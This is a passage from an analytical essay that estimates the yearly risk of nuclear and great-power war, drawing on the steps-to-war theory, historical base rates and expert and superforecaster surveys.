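| First three factors rise by half | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1 in 590 |
| Restraint also fails half as often | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 in 1,200 |

The first three factors each rise by only half, but together they more than triple the risk, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4. If restraint then fails half as often, the risk is still 1.7 times its original level. To cancel the whole increase, restraint would have to fail about 3 per cent of the time instead of 10.

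Small yearly risks also add up. A risk of 1 in 2,000 a year comes to about 2.5 per cent over 50 years, and a risk of 1 in 590 a year comes to about 8 per cent. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, makes the same point about a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, which comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, uses a similar chain from peace to crisis, conflict and nuclear use. He wants governments to reduce the risk at every step, but calls preventing crises the most important step and thinks it depends more on foreign policy than on deterrence. Halving any factor in the formula halves the risk, so the best factor to work on is the one that is easiest to change. Larger military budgets may be an expensive way to secure restraint, since Benmelech and Monteiro conclude that even sharp increases in spending bring only modest gains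 in deterrence.

The formula describes only one route to catastrophe. Leaders may also choose a preventive war after months of thought, without any error. Bunn adds that a leader might use nuclear weapons first to save a regime or an ally, to win an important victory or to force an opponent to back down. The total risk is the sum of the risks from all these routes, and short reaction time makes only some of them more likely. If half the risk came from routes where time mattered, doubling the chance of failing to resolve a problem in time would raise the total by half.

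### When the factors move together

Multiplying the chances of each step is correct only if each chance is calculated assuming the earlier steps have happened. Researchers usually know only the average chance of each step, and multiplying averages can be very misleading.

Suppose that half of all years are calm and half are tense. A calm year has 0.2 crises on average, and each of the other three chances is 4 per cent. A tense year has 0.8 crises on average, and each of the other chances is 16 per cent. The averages match the starting point in the table, but the average risk is about 1 in 600 a year instead of 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the tense years, when all four numbers are high at once.

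A single cause can raise more than one of the factors. Slovic and Lin warn that AI could both speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. People are also more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, so the chance of surviving an error on an ordinary day is a poor guide to the chance in a crisis.

Danger can also make leaders more careful. If all three pressures rise by half but fear makes governments cautious enough to have 0.25 crises a year instead of 0.75, the risk is about 1 in 1,800, close to where it started. Something like this may have happened after 1962, when the superpowers set up a hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests. However, leaders can respond only to dangers they notice. They would probably notice a rival's new missiles, but might not notice that software had removed the pauses in which their officers used to catch mistakes.

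After several crises with a rival end peacefully, a government may conclude that such crises don't get out of hand, become bolder and start more of them. India's increasingly ambitious strikes on Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025 may be an example. Doubling the number of crises would cancel the benefit of halving the chance that restraint fails in each one.

Arms racing may also stop mattering beyond a certain point. *The Nuclear Seduction* argues that the superpowers' arms race had little to do with the risk of nuclear war after the mid-1960s, because the race did not figure prominently in the crises in which they might have used nuclear weapons. This fits Waltz's view of large arsenals, but it is less plausible for a state whose arsenal is small enough that a rival could hope to destroy it.

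### The steps to war

The closest thing to a direct test of how these pressures combine comes from work on the "steps to war" theory of the American political scientist John Vasquez. He argues that states with a territorial dispute tend to look for allies, arm and refuse to back down, and that each of these moves makes the other side more hostile. Senese and Vasquez tested the theory in *The Steps to War*, using disputes between states from 1816 to 2001.

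The theory uses four main risk factors, which Rocha, in *O modelo Steps-to-War*, explains how researchers measure:

- **Territorial dispute:** at least one state threatens or uses force over a claim to land. A claim that the two sides pursue only through talks or courts does not count.
- **Outside alliance:** a state in the dispute has a formal military agreement with a third country.
- **Rivalry:** six or more past disputes traditionally make an enduring rivalry, and three to five an early one. Other researchers ask instead whether the two governments see each other as threatening enemies.
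- **Arms race:** both states build up their forces in competition with each other, faster than in earlier years.

Territory alone makes a large difference to the chance of war. Rocha reports an estimate by Senese and Vasquez that a territorial dispute has a 31.2 per cent chance of leading to war within five years, compared with 5.5 per cent for a dispute over policy and 6 per cent for one over a country's form of government.

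Sanders (2020), in *Correlates of War and Sino Revisionism*, summarises how the estimated chance of war rises as the other factors are added. The odds in the last column are the chance of war divided by the chance of peace.

| Factors present | Chance of war | Odds of war |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial dispute | 15% | 0.18 |
| Territorial dispute and rivalry | 45% | 0.82 |
| The same, with outside alliances | 65% | 1.9 |
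| The same, with an arms race | 90% | 9 |

Adding rivalry multiplies the odds of war by about 4.6, alliances by 2.3 and an arms race by 4.8. Rivalry seems to matter more than an arms race when the effects are measured in percentage points, but odds give a fairer comparison because a chance that is already 65 per cent cannot double.

These figures are a better guide to the pattern than to the size of the risk. Sanders gives 15 per cent for a territorial dispute alone, about half of Rocha's figure, so the estimate evidently depends heavily on the data and method. The 90 per cent figure also probably comes from few cases, since mutual build-ups are rare even among rivals, and disputes with all four factors would be rarer still.

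Other tests support the general pattern. Vasquez (2004), in *The Probability of War, 1816-1992*, compared pairs of states that had fought each other with pairs that had not, and found that each factor raised the probability of war, with alliances having the weakest effect. Colaresi and Thompson (2005), in *Alliances, Arms Buildups and Recurrent Conflict*, used a separate model for 1919 to 1995 and found that repeated crises between territorial rivals were more likely to escalate to war when both sides were arming and one had stronger outside support than the other.

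### Why the Cold War was different

The theory fits the period before nuclear weapons much better than the period after. Senese and Vasquez (2005), in *Assessing the Steps to War*, found full support for it from 1816 to 1945 but only partial support from 1946 to 1992. In the later period, repeated disputes raised the probability of war only up to a point. After many disputes, states seemed to fall into a routine of confrontations that stopped short of war.

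The effect of alliances also reversed. According to Rocha, a territorial dispute was more likely to lead to war before 1945 if the states had outside allies, but less likely between 1946 and 1989. The superpowers may have restrained their allies, or potential attackers may have feared bringing in a nuclear power.

Later studies of defensive alliances have conflicting results partly because they cover different lengths of time. According to Rocha, Johnson and Leeds found in 2011 that states with defensive allies were 20 per cent less likely to become targets in a dispute. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers found in 2015 that disputes and wars were more common just after states signed such alliances. They compared the five years before each signing with the five years after, while Johnson and Leeds looked at the alliance's whole life. Both findings could be right if a new alliance alarms a rival at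 first and deters it later.

Sanders tested the theory on Asia, where a war between the United States and China would probably start. In 461 pairings of states in disputes over about fifty years, he found strong evidence that territorial claims, rivalry, alliances and arms races were associated with violence short of war, but no statistical evidence that they made war more likely. China was often violent in its disputes but seldom went to war.

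That result is only weak reassurance, because wars are so rare that a study of one region can easily miss a real effect on them. The same factors did predict smaller clashes, which are far more common. In the formula, these factors appear to raise the number of crises in Asia, but their effect on the later steps is unknown.

### Slantchev's objections

In *The Steps to War*, a review of the book, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2009) raises several problems with this research, including that one set of tests ignores the order of events. These tests record whether two states ever had allies, repeated disputes or an arms race at any point in their history, and whether they ever fought a war. Two states that fought a war, then armed and settled their next dispute peacefully would look the same as two that armed first and then fought. Arming might have kept the peace in the first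 pair, but the tests would count it as a step towards war.

Other tests avoid some of this by checking whether the factors were present in a particular dispute and whether that dispute became a war. But Slantchev thinks the danger of confusing cause and effect is greatest in these tests. States may arm and find allies because they expect to fight, so these steps could be failed attempts to prevent a war that was coming anyway. An aggressive nationalist leader might also use a territorial claim as a pretext for a war they want for other reasons.

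Susan Sample answered part of this in a historical study, *Anticipating War?* (2016). She found that states prepare for wars they expect, but that the final preparations come after relations have deteriorated in the way the theory predicts. If so, the expectation of war partly results from the earlier steps and cannot replace them as an explanation. But this finding concerns wars that grew out of continuing territorial conflicts. It does not show how often relations worsened in the same way and then recovered, or rule out Slantchev's nationalist leader.

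Slantchev also complains that nobody in the theory ever decides to start a war. Hostility rises until a crisis supposedly gets out of control through some random process, but he writes, "I do not know of any stochastic process that can start a war". The omission is even odder because the data record only deliberate acts that a government has approved.

Fearon's bargaining model can help explain some of the missing decisions. Rocha argues that land with resources, people or a strategic position creates a commitment problem, and that leaders may refuse to divide land they consider sacred or essential to national identity. A series of deliberate acts can also lead to a war that neither side chose at the start. A false alarm is close to the random process that Slantchev says he has never seen.

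He also asks why diplomats would spend nearly four centuries following policies that lead to war without learning from them. The Cold War results suggest that they did learn, or that nuclear weapons forced them to. This helps explain why the theory works less well after 1945, but also makes it harder to apply the older probabilities to nuclear powers today.

Even if we accept the theory, it covers only part of the argument about catastrophic war. Its four factors include arms races and one kind of grievance, territorial claims, but none measures how much time leaders had to decide.

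### What 77 years without a major war can show

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so at least two nuclear states have existed for 77 years. In that time, no two nuclear states have fought a full-scale war. They have fought smaller ones, and some datasets count the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan as a war because it killed about 1,000 soldiers. Bunn describes the two countries' 2025 clash as the first large-scale air combat between nuclear-armed states, with missile and drone strikes.

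If the risk of a major war is p every year, the chance of getting through 77 years without one is (1 − p)<sup>77</sup>. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 4 per cent, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper limit on the yearly risk. Much lower risks fit the record too:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without a major war | Chance of a major war in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
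| 1 in 2,000 | 96% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 22% |
| 1 in 25 | 4% | 64% |

The record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 1 in 25, but it does little to distinguish between lower risks. Someone who thought in 1949 that 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100 were equally likely should now consider 1 in 2,000 only about twice as likely as 1 in 100.

The calculation also assumes that the risk was the same every year, which is almost certainly false. According to Bunn, President Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was one in three. Even with no risk at any other time, that one crisis would make the average about 0.4 per cent a year. We can infer little about next year's risk from such an average unless we know whether there will be a crisis.

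Some dangers do not appear in the historical record because the situation that would have triggered them never arose. Bunn reports that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukraine never came close enough to retaking Crimea to test that estimate, so it could still have been right even though Russia has not used nuclear weapons.

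We also cannot tell from the record whether recent pressures have raised the risk. If the annual risk of a major war had doubled from 0.5 to 1 per cent in 2022, the chance of one over the following five years would have risen from about 2.5 to 5 per cent, so we would most likely have seen no war whether or not the risk had doubled.

### Whether great wars have become rarer

A longer history might show whether the peace since 1945 is unusual. The political scientist Jack Levy calculated that, judging by the previous five centuries, the great powers had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of avoiding war with each other from 1945 to 1989. That would suggest something important had changed, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons.

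Siverson and Ward (2002) argue in *The Long Peace* that the answer depends on which states we count. The United States and Russia have never fought a war against each other, so their peace in the Cold War was nothing new. Across all pairs of major powers from 1816 to 2000, Siverson and Ward put the probability of a 42-year peace at about one in three. But Levy asked about peace among all the great powers at once, which is harder to keep than peace between any two of them. Many of the 42-year periods they counted also overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

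Their other comparison adjusts for the number of pairs of major powers that could have fought. From 1816 to 1913, these pairs were at war for 6.5 of 1,476 pair-years, or 0.4 per cent. From 1947 to 1989, the figure was 8.25 of 628, or 1.3 per cent, entirely because of the Korean War. By this measure, the Cold War was about three times as warlike as the century before 1914. But it leaves out both world wars and counts a month of fighting in Korea the same as a month across Europe.

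In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analyzed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among the larger wars, roughly three in ten of those that exceeded any given death toll also exceeded ten times that toll. When a few huge wars cause most of the deaths, long periods without one are normal even if the underlying risk stays the same. Clauset estimated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

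Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in his 2019 book *Only the Dead*. He separated how often states begin to use force from how far a war grows once it starts. States began to use force less often after the Cold War, but the rate did not fall steadily over the longer period, and he found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow enormous. In the formula, his results would mean fewer crises after 1989 but no improvement in the later steps.

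Clauset's and Braumoeller's work is a good reason not to treat the long peace as proof of safety, but it doesn't prove that the risk is unchanged or imply that another world war is due. If the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945 had halved the chance of an enormous war, Clauset's data would probably be too sparse to reveal it.

Shawn Davies, an analyst at Uppsala University, still considers a truly global war a fairly remote possibility despite the recent rise in conflicts between states, according to *Države u ratu*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Alo. He thinks a weaker commitment to NATO's mutual defence makes a world war less likely, because fewer countries would be drawn in, but makes regional wars between great powers, including nuclear ones, more likely.

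### What forecasters and experts expect

Forecasters can take account of changes too recent to show up in historical statistics. The largest systematic survey of nuclear risk experts is Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, published with the Forecasting Research Institute in October 2024. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The median estimate was 5 per cent among 110 experts and 1 per cent among 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The public's estimate was about twice that of the experts, according to the survey's online summary.

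The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about a longer period in a 2022 tournament known as the XPT. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports a median estimate of 8 per cent among experts and 4 per cent among superforecasters for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100. In that tournament a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or roughly 800 million people. Spreading each forecast evenly over its period makes them easier to compare:

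| Survey and group | Event | Forecast | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Nuclear Network, experts | 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 1 in 410 |
| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 1 in 2,100 |
| XPT, experts | a tenth of humanity | 8% by 2100 | 1 in 940 |
| XPT, superforecasters | a tenth of humanity | 4% by 2100 | 1 in 1,900 |

The superforecasters gave almost the same yearly risk for a catastrophe about eighty times as deadly. They may expect the danger to grow later in the century, and the two groups were not identical. But people also struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, and the XPT forecasters were unsure how to work out a base rate for such a rare event.

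The experts' figure is also hard to reconcile with the model by Barrett and colleagues, which gave a median risk of 0.9 per cent a year for a launch in response to a false alarm. That is nearly four times the experts' estimate for nuclear catastrophe from all causes. Some of the gap may arise because a single launch could kill fewer than 10 million people, but most of it probably arises because the model assumes a high chance that a leader would fire.

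Both groups' forecasts may be unreliable. People who think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to become nuclear experts. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next year or two, where predicting little change often works well. Nobody can check either forecast before 2045, and even then, a peaceful outcome would be consistent with both a 1 and a 5 per cent risk.

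Shorter-term forecasts offer a better test. In Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, a speaker explained how forecasters had broken recent conflicts into earlier warning events and produced estimates within 12 hours, including on tensions between India and Pakistan. Researchers can score hundreds of forecasts like these and learn which forecasters are reliable about the early steps toward nuclear war. Forecasts of the step from limited fighting to nuclear war would still be almost impossible to score.

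Surveys that ask a broader question can produce much more alarming figures. In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 357 strategists and forecasting specialists, and about 40 per cent expected another world war within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, not their estimate of its probability. If everyone who expected a war thought it more likely than not, and everyone else thought it less likely than not, the average probability could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. A world war might also stay conventional or kill fewer than 10 million people.

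None of these overall forecasts isolates the effect of faster competition, arming or grievances. An expert who answers 5 per cent may be worried about Ukraine, Taiwan, new missiles or faulty sensors, and the number does not show how much each contributes. To isolate the effect of reaction time, a survey would have to ask the same people to estimate the risk if leaders had, say, 20 minutes to decide, and then if they had 10.

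Of the six policies considered in the 2024 survey, crisis-communication networks and fail-safe reviews were rated the most effective at reducing the risk. In a fail-safe review, a nuclear-armed state checks its own forces for ways a launch could happen by accident. Experts thought such reviews would cut the risk by 20 per cent, and superforecasters thought 10 per cent. By the experts' estimates, the probability of a catastrophe by 2045 would fall from 5 to 4 per cent.

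Both policies help people resolve errors in time, so these answers suggest that respondents think mistakes account for a noticeable share of the danger. But the answers are opinions about cause and effect, not measurements of it. According to a Belfer Center article on the same survey, respondents also judged how particular geopolitical developments would change the risk, and those judgments are opinions too.

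Splitting the question into stages would make it easier to see where people disagree. The Carnegie Endowment's pilot study *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) compared skilled forecasters' and subject experts' estimates of the chance of nuclear use and of escalation afterwards. Two people could both put the risk of a large nuclear war at 1 per cent for different reasons. One might expect a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use and a 10 per cent chance that it would then spread, while the other might expect 2 per cent and 50 per cent. The first would care more about preventing any nuclear use, and the second about stopping a war after the first explosion.
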